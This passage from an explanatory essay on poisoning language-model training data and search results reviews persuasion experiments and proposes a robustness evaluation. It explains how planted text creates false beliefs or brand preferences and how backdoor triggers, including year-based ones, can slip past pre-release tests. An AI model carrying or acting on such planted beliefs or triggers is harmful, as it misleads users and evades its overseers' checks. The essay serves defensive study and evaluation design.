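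A random choice would give 20%. Listing sponsored books first in the chat made no clear difference compared with the search engine, so most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote about them. A model with a planted preference for one kettle might therefore help the company much more by praising it than by listing it first.

The researchers revealed which books were sponsored and again offered participants a dollar instead of their book. In the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

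### Whether noticing helps

Users who notice a slant aren't necessarily protected from it. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, people who recognised the bias were swayed about as much as those who didn't, though people who said they knew more about AI were swayed slightly less. These are correlations, since the researchers couldn't randomly assign who noticed the bias or knew more about AI. Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned the warning and labels, but the small drop in sponsored choices could be due to chance.

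Other warnings have worked better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning before the conversation. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT was less persuasive to participants who read that its training data favoured the political party they opposed. People may need a reason to distrust what the chatbot tells them, and a sponsorship label may not be enough.

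But ChatGPT was correcting misconceptions about economics in that experiment, so the warning made people more resistant to the view most economists hold. Telling everyone that chatbots contain propaganda could likewise protect people from planted claims but make them less willing to accept corrections.

### Instructed models and poisoned models

None of these experiments used a model with poisoned training data. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, or at least to take a side, which probably made them more persuasive than most poisoned models would be.

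A model instructed to persuade argues for its position throughout the conversation and answers the user's objections. Belief manipulation only makes a planted claim more likely to appear in an answer. Nothing directs the model to mention the Harlan Bridge when a user asks about something else, and it may give the true answer when the user asks again.

Instructed models also argue for their side almost every time. GPT-4o promoted a conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. By contrast, the planted claims in Zhang and colleagues' experiment made finished chatbots favour the planted side at most 25 percentage points more often. If each of those extra cases were a full argument that raised belief by 13.6 points, the average rise among people who asked would be at most 0.25 × 13.6 = 3.4 points. A bare statement would presumably have less effect than an argument.

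The amount of information matters too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with elite competitive debaters, among other people, in 18,978 conversations. AI moved people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only matched debaters who had received extra coaching. Those debaters still moved people by 9.7 points, so short messages can be persuasive, though these were written by people trying to win an argument.

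Poisoning could be more effective than these comparisons suggest. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), but users of a poisoned chatbot would not be warned. A poisoned model can also generate false support for a claim, as one did when it gave a false area for Texas. In retrieval poisoning, the attacker writes the page that the chatbot summarises and can include as many false details as they like.

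Poisoning could also defeat a safeguard that works on models instructed to promote false claims. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by roughly two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed. Sometimes it began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. The instruction works only if the model can distinguish true claims from false ones. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents mostly represented the planted claims as true, so the same instruction would probably not stop them from repeating those claims.

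Some of the effect also remained despite the instruction, because the model could still select true facts that pointed to a false conclusion. An attacker could do the same by planting only accurate but one-sided text.

### How long the change lasts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Lin and colleagues measured each person's change right after the conversation and estimated that slightly more than a third of it remained more than a month later. When they compared the groups directly, about a quarter of the effect on candidate preference remained, and it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Fewer people took part in the follow-up, so a small lasting effect would have been hard to detect.

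Less is known about how long false factual beliefs last. For ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues ended each session with a second chatbot conversation that corrected every false claim from the first. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is good evidence that people give up a false belief when they learn that a chatbot misled them, but users of a poisoned chatbot would rarely find out.

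Misled participants also didn't become much more willing to spread the theory. Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post before and after the conversation and to say how likely they were to share it. With Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4, the share of participants willing to post in favour of the theory rose by about 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance, even though their private belief rose by over 20 points. When the models argued against the theory, that share fell by 23.9 points across all the models tested.

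### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

Chatbots seem to be at least as good at correcting false beliefs as at creating them. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, the model changed belief in a conspiracy theory by similar amounts on average whether it argued for or against the theory, but large changes were more common when it argued against. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of the participants who were given arguments against the theory, compared with 7% of those given arguments for it.

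*Just the Facts* (2026) tested why conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The effect was much weaker when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Cutting the conversations to about half their usual length did not detectably weaken the effect, and neither did telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them.

A chatbot can undo some of the harm that planted text causes elsewhere. Someone who has read on social media that the Harlan Bridge failed its inspection could ask a chatbot and learn that it passed. But this depends on the chatbot having good information, and in a data void, where little reliable material exists, it may have only the planted pages.

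### Who asks, and who checks

The main reason to doubt that false or slanted answers change many minds is that few people may see them. The audits found planted claims mainly in answers to narrow questions that few people ask. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also call exposure a critical bottleneck for political persuasion, because it is unclear whether people will hold long, demanding conversations about politics with a chatbot unless they are paid. Outside an experiment, people also hear from friends, newspapers and opposing campaigns.

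Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a chatbot whether the Harlan Bridge is safe, and planted text has raised its rate of false answers from 3% to 40%. The planted text then gives 370 more people a false answer. The unreliable LLM persuaded 48% of people without feedback, and at that rate the attacker would mislead about 180 of the 370. A rumour on local social media could easily mislead as many people.

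Figures on general use measure the potential audience, but not how many people ask about a planted claim. Jones and colleagues cite 2025 research which found that most ChatGPT messages asked for information or practical guidance, a category that ranges from recipes to symptoms. ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users at the time. Salvi and colleagues cite more specific figures for shopping. An estimated 30% to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and an estimated 23% or so made a purchase with its help in December 2025. Companies that plant product recommendations may therefore have a more certain audience than governments that plant obscure news stories.

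*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), an experiment with a representative US sample, provides indirect evidence that many users don't check sources. On average, participants trusted AI search less than ordinary search. Links and citations raised their trust in AI search, even when wrong or invented. If most participants had opened the links, the invented ones should have lowered their trust.

The main reply to the sceptics is that chatbots have so many users that even false answers on an obscure subject could reach many people. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asked about a subject on which someone had planted text, that would be 120,000 people a week. The planted claim may also reach users who don't ask about it, because a model can apply it in other answers, as with the false oven temperature.

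Trust in AI could increase the effect of false or slanted answers, though the evidence is mixed. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, but that frequent users were harder to persuade. If experience with AI makes people more sceptical, the danger may decrease somewhat as they get used to it.

Experience best teaches people to doubt a chatbot when they find out that an answer was wrong, and on many subjects they don't. A driver who avoids the Harlan Bridge because a chatbot called it unsafe never learns that it was safe. A patient who follows bad medical advice and recovers anyway may trust the chatbot more. The sceptical case is therefore weakest for health and local questions, where people have practical reasons to ask and may act on the answer straight away.

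The evidence is also weaker for languages with little text on the web, where data voids are more common and users have fewer other sources to compare. The large persuasion experiments took place in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Poland, so they show little about how readily a Welsh or Basque speaker would believe a false answer that no other page in that language contradicts.

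## What a robustness evaluation would measure

To decide how much to worry about planted text, a developer needs to know how much the deployed chatbot's answers would change if an attacker with a given budget planted it. The budget could be a number of comments, web pages, dollars or months. A useful result might be that 10,000 comments on other people's websites raise the rate of false answers about an obscure bridge from 3% to 5%. Calling a chatbot robust without naming a budget means very little, since almost any model will repeat a falsehood if enough of its training text contains it.

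### Why existing tests don't answer this

Capability benchmarks mostly cover subjects that nobody has poisoned. None of the attacks that Sun and colleagues tested in *PoisonForge* changed any benchmark score by more than 3.4 percentage points. Churina and colleagues found that after training on texts that included falsehoods, their 7-billion-parameter model did much better on a test of formal logic, while its scores for truthfulness and alignment mostly stayed about the same. A developer who looked only at those three results might have concluded that the update had gone well.

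Audits of deployed chatbots include questions about planted claims, but auditors don't know how much planted text the model trained on and have no version trained without it for comparison. If a chatbot repeats a propaganda claim in 5% of its answers, the model may have trained on a large amount of planted text with little effect, or it may never have trained on any. Asking the chatbot more questions wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

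### Effect and dose

The central quantity is the effect at a given dose, *d*:

effect(*d*) = share of planted answers from the poisoned model − share from the clean model

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, score attacks in nearly this way. They poisoned the preference data of 22 models so that a trigger would make the model mention a chosen name, such as Tesla, and they trained a clean copy of each model for comparison. Their two scores are:

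attack success = *f*(trigger) − *f*(clean)

stealth = 1 − |*f*(no trigger) − *f*(clean)|

Here *f* is the share of answers that mention the name. Unlike the usual attack success rate, this "attack success" subtracts the baseline, so figures from different benchmarks may not be comparable even when their labels are almost the same.

An evaluation would need to test several poison rates, because a model that looks safe at a low rate can fail at a higher one. Fu and colleagues varied the poison from 0.01% to 5% of the preference data and found that the logarithm of *f* rose roughly linearly with the poison rate. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, the fitted line gives a frequency of 0.25% at a poison rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%.

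For this model and name, the fitted curve shows almost no effect at low poison rates, which seems to contradict the researchers' conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. The curve also can't hold at higher rates, since it passes 100% at a poison rate of about 5.2%. Testers should therefore measure the effect at the poison rates they care about and not extend a fitted curve beyond the rates they tested.

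The design of the attack matters as much as the amount of poisoned data. When Fu and colleagues changed only the trigger phrase, attack success for the same model and name ranged from about 5% to 97%. An evaluation that tries only one attack may therefore mainly measure how effective that attack is rather than how robust the model is.

### What else to measure

Persistence is the shift after post-training divided by the shift before it. Fendley and colleagues instead define it as the attack success rate after a change to the model, such as fine-tuning or a defence. Their figure is closer to what users experience, while the ratio isolates what post-training removed. The ratio becomes unreliable when the remaining shift is small. In Graf and colleagues' brand-preference experiments, planted text without conversation labels shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before fine-tuning and −0.3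 points after. The resulting persistence of −2% is presumably noise around zero. It is better to report both shifts, with their margins of error, alongside the ratio.

Spillover is the share of answers on subjects the attacker didn't target that contain the planted content. Attackers want it low, and in *PoisonForge* it averaged 0.47%. But most requests are about other subjects. Suppose an attack targets poems, and 100 of every 10,000 requests ask for one. At the average success rate of 38.8%, about 39 poems would contain the planted content, and so would about 47 of the other 9,900 answers. The attack's precision, the share of affected answers that the attacker wanted, would be 45%. Even very low spillover can therefore help a defender detect the attack, if the planted content is unusual enough to notice.

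Depth of belief covers whether the model applies a claim elsewhere, defends it and represents it as true. When Slocum and colleagues asked about events after the model's training data ended, the unchanged model declined to answer about half the time and the fine-tuned model only 20% of the time. Their scores leave out these refusals, but a chatbot that used to say "I don't know" and now gives a false answer has changed a great deal for the user. An evaluation should therefore count true answers, false answers, unclear answers and refusals separately.

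The unchanged model also often favoured the false version of these events. The researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so the false version, in which nothing happened, seemed more plausible. Without testing the unchanged model, a tester could easily have blamed the planted text for errors the model was already making.

Transfer is the shift on new wordings or in another language, divided by the shift on wordings like those in the planted text. Churina and colleagues asked about each fact in ten formats, including a plain question, a sentence to complete, a negated true-or-false statement and multiple choice. In their hockey example, the poisoned model answered "ball" to the direct and true-or-false questions, but often gave long or malformed answers when they restricted the format. Depending on the format, a test that used only one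 could have found either that the attack completely succeeded or that the model failed to answer properly.

The detection rate is the share of poisoned models, or poisoned documents, that a check flags. An evaluation also needs to report the false alarm rate, because a check that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Fendley and colleagues also distinguish between how hard the planted text is to detect and how hard the finished poisoned model is to detect. An attack can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

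The attacker's cost is the number of pages to try, given by the HALFLIFE formula, times the cost of each attempt. A defence that makes posting ten times as expensive is valuable even if it doesn't change the model. The effect on users is roughly the number of people who ask, times the increase in the share of false answers, times the share of people who believe them.

The table shows how much of this the two benchmarks cover in their main experiments.

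| Quantity | Calculation | Fu and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion probability | Planted documents in the training set ÷ pages tried | No | No |
| Effect by dose | Poisoned model − clean model, at several doses | Yes | Mostly one dose |
| Persistence | Shift after post-training ÷ shift before | No | No |
| Spillover | Share of other answers with planted content | Only as behaviour without the trigger | Yes |
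| Depth of belief | Application, challenge and internal tests | No | No |
| Transfer | Shift on new wordings or languages ÷ original shift | New triggers only | New inputs, in English |
| Detection rate | Poisoned models flagged ÷ all poisoned models | No | No |
| Attacker's cost | Pages to try × cost per attempt | No | No |
| Effect on users | People asking × effect × share persuaded | No | No |

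Both benchmarks assume the attacker has already got the text into the training data, and they measure nothing beyond the model's output. This scope is sensible for comparing models, but neither benchmark produces the number a developer needs.

### A protocol

The evaluation starts with a set of claims that would do little harm if they spread. Some should be invented, such as the inspection result of a bridge that doesn't exist, so that the tester knows no other text about them exists. Others should be real but trivial, such as the year a small library opened, so that planted text has to compete with accurate text. The four groups of claims used by Slocum and colleagues, which range from plausible recent events to violations of basic physics, are a good way to vary plausibility. For invented claims like the bridge inspection, the tester should decide at random whether the planted text says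 "passed" or "failed", so that a model that already tends to call bridges unsafe isn't mistaken for a poisoned one.

Results from trivial claims, such as those about libraries, may not carry over to elections or vaccines, because developers may train their models to be careful about those subjects. Testers could include a few invented but politically sensitive subjects, as long as they keep the poisoned model in-house.

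The tester then adds the planted text to a private copy of the raw crawled pages and runs the developer's real filters on it. Publishing the text on the live web would be more realistic, but other companies' crawlers would copy it and people might believe it. The private test measures how much planted text survives extraction and filtering, but finding out how many websites would have accepted the text requires a separate survey.

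The next step is to train the poisoned and clean models, which need the same architecture, the same training schedule and, apart from the planted text, the same data in the same order. Halder and colleagues, for example, kept every clean document, inserted planted sequences at random points, and compared the two models after the same amount of training.

A tester can plant many claims in one poisoned run, since a separate pair of runs for every claim would cost far too much. *Hubble* (2025), which built a set of open models to study memorisation, inserted texts on copyright, privacy and leaked test questions into the same training runs. It also trained three smaller models, each with only one kind of insertion, to check that the kinds barely affected one another. A poisoning evaluation could plant 200 claims in one run, 40 at each of five doses, and hold back another 40 as controls. Claims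 on unrelated subjects probably won't interfere with one another much, but the tester should check.

The tester then measures both models before and after the developer's full post-training. The questions must be new to the models. Sun and colleagues used 500 unseen inputs for each targeted task and another 500 from 50 unrelated tasks. It would also help if the question writers had never seen the planted documents, since people who have seen them tend to repeat the documents' wording.

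The last step is to test each finished model with search, using a private search index with and without the planted pages. Here is a made-up result for one claim:

| False answers | Planted pages not in the index | Planted pages in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 3% | 30% |
| Poisoned model | 12% | 45% |

Training on the planted text alone adds 9 percentage points, and retrieving it alone adds 27. Doing both gives 45%, which is 6 points more than the 39% expected if the two effects simply added up. Tests that poison only the training data or only the search results would miss those extra 6 points.

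The tester should write down the doses, the main questions and the pass mark before seeing any results. With 200 claims, five doses and several languages, a tester who chooses afterwards can almost always find a comparison that makes the model look good or bad.

### How many answers are enough

Suppose the clean model gives a false answer 5% of the time, and the developer wants to know if poisoning has raised this to 8%. The usual formula for the number of answers needed from each model is:

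*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With *p*₁ = 0.05 and *p*₂ = 0.08, *n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,050 answers per model. Telling 5% from 6% would take about 8,150. By this standard, Graf and colleagues had too few held-out questions, 20 for each brand pair, to draw strong conclusions about the small shifts that remained after fine-tuning.

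The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but repeated answers to the same question are correlated. If 50 questions are asked 21 times each, and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.3, the 1,050 answers contain about as much information as 150 independent ones. Asking each question a million times would only raise this to about 167. Writing more questions helps much more. Comparing the two models question by question also helps much more, because they will usually get the same questions wrong.

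A more serious problem is that two training runs can differ by chance. Asking a thousand questions can show that one poisoned model is worse than one clean model, but not that the planted text made it worse. When Sun and colleagues repeated some experiments with three random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run), the standard deviation of attack success was up to almost 7 percentage points. If false-answer rates varied that much between runs, detecting a 3-point rise in the rate for a single claim would take about 85 poisoned and 85 clean runs. With a standard deviation of 1 point, two of each would be enough, although the formula behind these estimates underestimates how many runs are needed when the number is so small.

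Rates near 5% probably vary much less between runs than attack success rates near 40%, but the variation is still a strong reason to plant many claims in each run. If the tester chooses at random which claims to plant, chance differences between runs affect planted and unplanted claims alike, so comparing the two groups within one model removes much of the noise. I would still be wary of any result from a single run.

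The pass mark should require the upper end of the margin of error on the difference between the two models to stay below a fixed limit. Requiring only "no significant difference" is worse, because a model will always pass a small enough test. If both models give false answers to 5% of 1,050 questions, the 95% margin on the difference is about 1.9 points either way, which would meet a limit of 3 points but not a limit of 1.

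### The problem of the denominator

The dose is probably the quantity that misleads people most, although it looks like the easiest to report. Common Crawl contains roughly 40,000 English-language Pravda pages. At an assumed 500 tokens each, they total 20 million tokens, which would be 0.0002% of an assumed 10-trillion-token training set even if every page passed the filters. The lowest dose that Graf and colleagues tested for planted preferences was 0.001%, five times as high, so the Pravda pages look negligible by this measure.

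Now suppose that 400 of those pages are about one Ukrainian village, and that the training set contains only 100 other documents about it. The 400 pages are 0.000002% of all the tokens, far below the range tested on that scale, but 80% of the documents on the village. Churina and colleagues measured doses in this second way and tested 10% to 100%, so 80% is near the top of their range. The 400 pages also outnumber the 250 documents that were enough to create a gibberish backdoor.

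Nobody knows which way of measuring the amount of poisoned text best predicts changes in belief. The backdoor experiments suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters most. *Hubble*, by contrast, compared training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens and found that models memorise the same inserted text less well when it makes up a smaller share of the training data. Planted beliefs could follow either pattern, or could depend mainly on how much accurate text there is on the subject.

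An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by changing one thing at a time. Each row of the table uses 100 planted documents about an invented subject, and the last three columns give the expected effect compared with the first row.

| Accurate documents | Training set | If the number matters | If the share of the training set matters | If the share of the topic matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
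| 25 | 100 billion tokens | – | – | – |
| 25 | 500 billion tokens | Same | Weaker | Same |
| 400 | 100 billion tokens | Same | Same | Weaker |

Until someone has done this at a reasonable scale, an evaluation should report the dose per corpus and per topic, and the number of planted documents and tokens. It should also report how many times the model trained on each document, since training six times on ten documents may not have the same effect as training once on sixty different ones.

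The planted share of a topic's documents depends on how broadly the tester defines the topic. Suppose a training set has 500 documents that mention the Harlan Bridge, of which 120 discuss its inspection, and 100 of those 120 are planted. The planted share is 20% for the bridge and 83% for its inspection. The 83% figure is probably more useful for predicting how the model will answer a direct question about the inspection, and the 20% figure for a general question about the bridge. Testers should define both topics before training, for example as all documents that name the bridge and all documents that also mention an inspection.

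### Smaller models and shorter training

Few developers will train their largest model twice just to test it, so most evaluations will use substitutes that take much less computing. Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours on four machines with high-end processors to train one model with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, while Sun and colleagues completed about 550 fine-tuning runs in 275 processor-hours.

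Tests on small models could overstate or understate how vulnerable large models are, and nobody can say which. In *PoisonBench*, larger Qwen 2.5 models were more vulnerable, while larger Yi 1.5 models were less so. Size also had opposite effects in the experiments on brand preferences and harmful commands. There is no correction factor for converting a result from a 1-billion-parameter model to a model hundreds of times as large.

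Small choices in training can matter more than a model's size, as the gap between LoRA and full training in *PoisonForge* showed. Sun and colleagues also compared training a model only on the answers in its examples with training it on the users' instructions as well. Including the instructions cut average attack success from 38.6% to 17.7%. Testing a substitute that differs from the real model in either respect could give a badly wrong result.

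Sun and colleagues tried to predict attack success without training a model. Their classifier used features such as the length of the output and the kind of content planted to sort attacks into high, medium and low success. It was right 71% of the time on the task it was trained on, but only 48% and 38% of the time on two other tasks, the second little better than guessing among three options. After they added the length of the user's input as a feature and trained on more than one task, accuracy rose to 75% and 83%. These results are encouraging, but input length took only three values because there were only three tasks, so the improvement could reflect almost any other difference between them.

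Another shortcut is resumed training, in which the tester takes a partly trained model, adds the planted text and continues from there. This tends to exaggerate the effect if little clean training follows, as in Churina and colleagues' experiment. A fairer version would start midway through training and use the rest of the developer's real training data and post-training, but it still couldn't reproduce poison that entered at the very beginning.

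Substitutes are probably good enough for comparing defences, because a filter that removes most planted text does so at any model size. To estimate the actual rate of false answers, a developer should run at least one matched pair near full scale and check whether the substitute tests predicted the result.

### What theory says about very small doses

Halder and colleagues provide the most developed theory of how a model's overall quality falls as the poison rate grows. They measure the relative rise in perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) on clean text:

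Δ(ε) = perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model − 1 ≈ *C*ε^*a*

Here ε is the share of planted tokens, and the exponent *a* determines how quickly the damage disappears as ε falls. By a simple argument, *a* should be 2. Training ends near a minimum of the error, where a small change in the parameters raises the error by roughly the square of that change. A little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, so the error rises with ε². Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the error varies smoothly with the parameters and has a clear minimum.

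In their experiments, with models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, *a* was usually not a whole number. They think the reason is that much of what a model learns comes from rare examples. They show how this could work in a simplified model in which each training example carries information about only one of many separate quantities. A number *q* describes how common extreme examples are, and a cut-off limits the influence of any one example. With the best cut-off, the exponent depends on how much clean data there is:

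- With only a few clean examples per quantity, *a* = *q* / (*q* + 2).
- With plenty of clean examples per quantity, *a* = 2 − 2/*q*.

For *q* = 2, these give 0.5 and 1. In the first case, a single poisoned example can overwhelm the few clean ones, while in the second the clean examples dilute it. The first case resembles a data void, although the simplified model is a form of regression with no facts or topics.

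Testers cannot safely infer the effect of a realistic dose of poison from tests at high doses, partly because the exponent *a* varies between models. If the poison rate drops from 1% to 0.001%, the damage falls by a factor of a million when *a* is 2, by 1,000 when *a* is 1, and by only about 32 when *a* is 0.5. Halder and colleagues also warn that their law may not extend to arbitrarily small rates.

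The link between the simplified model and real language models also depends on assumptions that the researchers leave to future work. Even a perfect theory of Δ would not reveal a planted falsehood, because an attacker who wants to change one belief has good reason to leave the model's general quality unchanged.

### Why this can't rule out unknown backdoors

The protocol measures how a model responds to text that the tester planted, but it doesn't reveal what other people have already planted. The poisoned and clean models train on the same web pages, so a backdoor that someone else planted there would be in both, and comparing them wouldn't expose it.

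Testing every possible trigger is impractical if the trigger can be any string. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. At a million tests per second, trying them all would take about 32 years, and trying all four-token triggers would take 100,000 times as long. A tester would also have to recognise the planted behaviour when it appeared.

Even a large sample of ordinary questions can miss a backdoor, because ordinary questions don't contain the trigger. If 3,000 answers contain no sign of a backdoor, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 questions of that kind would activate it, but this limit doesn't apply to questions that contain the trigger.

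Some triggers are broader than a fixed string. Fu and colleagues poisoned examples labelled with the years 2024 and 2025 and left those labelled 2022 and 2023 clean. The models then also behaved badly when the label was 2026 or 2027, but not when it was 2020 or 2021. A tester could more easily find a trigger like this by accident, but it could also stay hidden through every test before release and start working when the year changes.

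A developer can still measure how good its auditors are. One team plants backdoors in some models and not in others, and a second team, which doesn't know which are which, tries to find them. If the second team finds 15 of 20 backdoors, its detection rate is 75%, but only for the kinds of backdoor the first team planted, and a real attacker may use a different kind.

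## The case for requiring such evaluations, and the objections

A developer could run an evaluation like this voluntarily. The argument for requiring one before release has five premises:

- Outsiders can get text into the data that developers train on.
- A small amount of planted text can change how a model behaves.
- The tests that developers normally run don't reveal the change.
- Many people rely on chatbots' answers.
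- Repairing a model after training is expensive or only partly works.

Developers should therefore measure, before releasing a model, how much planted text changes its answers.

These premises show that poisoning is a risk, but not that testing would reduce it. The evaluation can't find text that others have already planted, and testing helps only if developers act on the results, for example by choosing the filter or post-training method that leaves poisoning with the smallest effect.

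Supporters of a legal requirement must also explain why developers wouldn't run these evaluations on their own. One reason is that a false answer about the Harlan Bridge harms drivers and the town but does very little harm to the developer. Another is that a company that publishes a poor result looks worse than a rival that publishes nothing. A rule that applied to both companies would remove that disadvantage.

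### How well the evidence supports the premises

The premise about outsiders has the best support. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under EU law, lists text from Common Crawl and from the company's own crawler, which collected pages until about May 2026. The crawled sources include "community and general-interest sites", where members of the public can often post. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much planted text would get through its filters.

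It is plausible but unproven that a small amount of text is enough to poison the chatbots people use. Whether it is enough depends on what the attacker wants, and the argument rests on small models. The 250-document experiment planted only gibberish. In tests of beliefs planted in pretraining, the largest finished chatbot that researchers compared with a clean one had 7 billion parameters, and post-training sometimes removed most of the effect. The effect on a much larger model is hard to predict. When Halder and colleagues measured general damage from poisoning, both the constant and the exponent in their power law rose with model size. A larger model could therefore be more sensitive than a small one at a high dose and less sensitive at a low dose.

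The evidence that ordinary tests miss poisoning is much better, since benchmark scores barely moved in most of the experiments. Anthropic also expects backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch", according to a statement about its Claude Opus 4.6 model that NDTV quoted in February 2026.

Nobody disputes that many people use chatbots, but only the companies know how many ask about subjects on which someone has planted text.

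A poisoned model can be partly repaired without complete retraining, though DFRLab writes that complete retraining is the only fix. Corrective examples removed most of one planted language switch, but only a developer who knows what was planted can write them.

Developers also replace their models often, which limits how long any one poisoned model stays in use. But the new model may be poisoned too, because the planted pages may still be online for the next crawl. A planted preference could also pass from an older model to a newer one trained on its output. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

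### No proven campaign, and filters that may already work

No one has shown that a disinformation campaign changed a commercial chatbot through its training data. A sceptic can reasonably ask why regulators should require a test for a harm that may never have happened.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence, however, because outsiders have had no good way to find one. DFRLab couldn't test for the Pravda network's articles because most were newer than its model. Common Crawl began saving the English Pravda site in bulk only in late 2024, so models trained on 2026 crawls, such as GPT-6 Astra, are among the first that could have learned much from it. A completion test on older models can't show whether they did.

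The sceptic is right that the requirement should be proportionate to the evidence. Since there is no confirmed case, it makes sense to start with the cheap parts of the evaluation.

Another objection is that large developers already filter their data well. One of the cheapest parts of the evaluation also addresses this. OpenAI reports filtering for quality, duplicates, safety and personal information. It also screens for illegal content and uses a US government list of piracy sites to exclude some domains. None of these steps is aimed at false claims, and a comment saying that the Harlan Bridge failed its inspection is neither illegal nor obviously unsafe. OpenAI entered "N/A" in the optional box on the EU's disclosure form for other relevant information about data processing, though it may well have checks that it prefers not to describe.

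If the filters work against planted text, a developer can show this by testing them privately, without training a model. A company with good filters would lose very little if this test were required.

Smaller developers are probably more exposed to poisoning. DFRLab thinks they are more likely to rely on public datasets and less likely to filter them rigorously. Graf and colleagues point out that projects with open training data also publish their sources and filtering tools, which an attacker could study in advance. The same openness lets outsiders audit these models, which they can't do with GPT-6 Astra. A rule that covered only the largest companies would miss much of this risk, but compliance would have to be cheap if the rule applied to everyone.

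### What it would cost

Small paired runs are cheap by industry standards. Graf and colleagues' largest model took about nine hours on four machines. Assuming the usual eight processors per machine, that is about 288 processor-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour, one run costs about $860 and a matched pair about $1,700.

At full scale the objection is much stronger. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this small run took

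6 × 1.3 billion × 52 billion ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ operations.

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 25,000 times as many. At the same price per operation, one training run at that threshold would cost around $21 million. The leading models presumably cost far more, and a company might also have to delay a release while the second model trained.

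A developer could avoid most of this. It can use the model it intends to release as the clean baseline, so the test needs one extra run instead of two. It could avoid even that run by planting a few harmless invented claims in the real training data and holding back similar claims, chosen at random, as controls. If the finished model produces the planted claims more often than the held-back ones, by more than chance would explain, the planted text had an effect.

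The released chatbot would have a few false beliefs about bridges that don't exist. That seems a minor drawback, though the company should tell users about it. The method also can't show whether the planted text affected the chatbot's answers on other subjects, because there is no model trained without that text to compare it with.

Cost is a good reason not to require a full-scale matched pair for every release, but it doesn't justify requiring nothing, because a filter test, several small pairs and a set of invented claims in the main run would cost a tiny fraction of a large model's training budget.

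### Helping attackers, and deciding what is false

Published results could show attackers which weaknesses to target. The researchers who ran the 250-document experiment considered this risk and decided to publish. Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the planted text before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model. Defenders can use that advantage if they know the attack is practical.

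This is a good argument for publishing research on experimental models, but a weaker one for publishing test results on a named product. An attacker who reads that a company's filters miss a certain kind of comment can plant more such comments before the next crawl. The attacker is then effectively responding to the company's defenses instead of moving first.

Not all the results have to be public. A company could publish the overall effect at each dose and give the details, such as which texts passed which filters, only to a regulator. The EU's code of practice for advanced models already works roughly like this. Companies that sign it report to the EU's AI Office and, where necessary, publish a summary from which they can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards.

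Another worry is that someone has to decide what is false, and that governments or companies would use this power against views they dislike. The test itself can mostly avoid this problem by using invented claims, so that nobody has to rule on a disputed question. It measures how much text of a given kind and amount can change the model's answers, whatever position the text supports.

The objection also applies when a developer acts on the result. Suppose the test shows that comments on other people's websites have a large effect. The developer can give all comments less weight, which is even-handed but discounts a lot of honest discussion, or try to pick out the dishonest ones, which requires someone to judge them. A rule that required developers to measure and report the effect, but let them choose the remedy, would keep regulators out of most of these judgements. Companies would still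 have to make them, as they already do whenever they filter their data.

### Spending the money on search or on reliable sources

Money spent on testing might do more good elsewhere. Researchers have much better evidence that planted pages affect answers through web search than through training, and a search company can drop a bad page immediately. Paying for local reporting, or putting inspection records online, would fill data voids for both training and search.

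A developer that can run only one kind of test should probably start with the search tests, since they require no training and address the better-documented problem. But they can't fully replace the training tests, because a blocklist does nothing about a claim the model has already learned. Nobody can know whether the training effect is small enough to ignore without measuring it at least once.

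The argument for funding reliable sources is sound, but it is a weak objection to a testing requirement because the money comes from different budgets. If regulators dropped the requirement, AI companies would be unlikely to spend the savings on local newspapers.

### What the law requires now

The EU AI Act's article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk systems to have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)".

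This article doesn't cover most of what people ask chatbots. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review. Asking a general chatbot about a bridge normally isn't a high-risk use.

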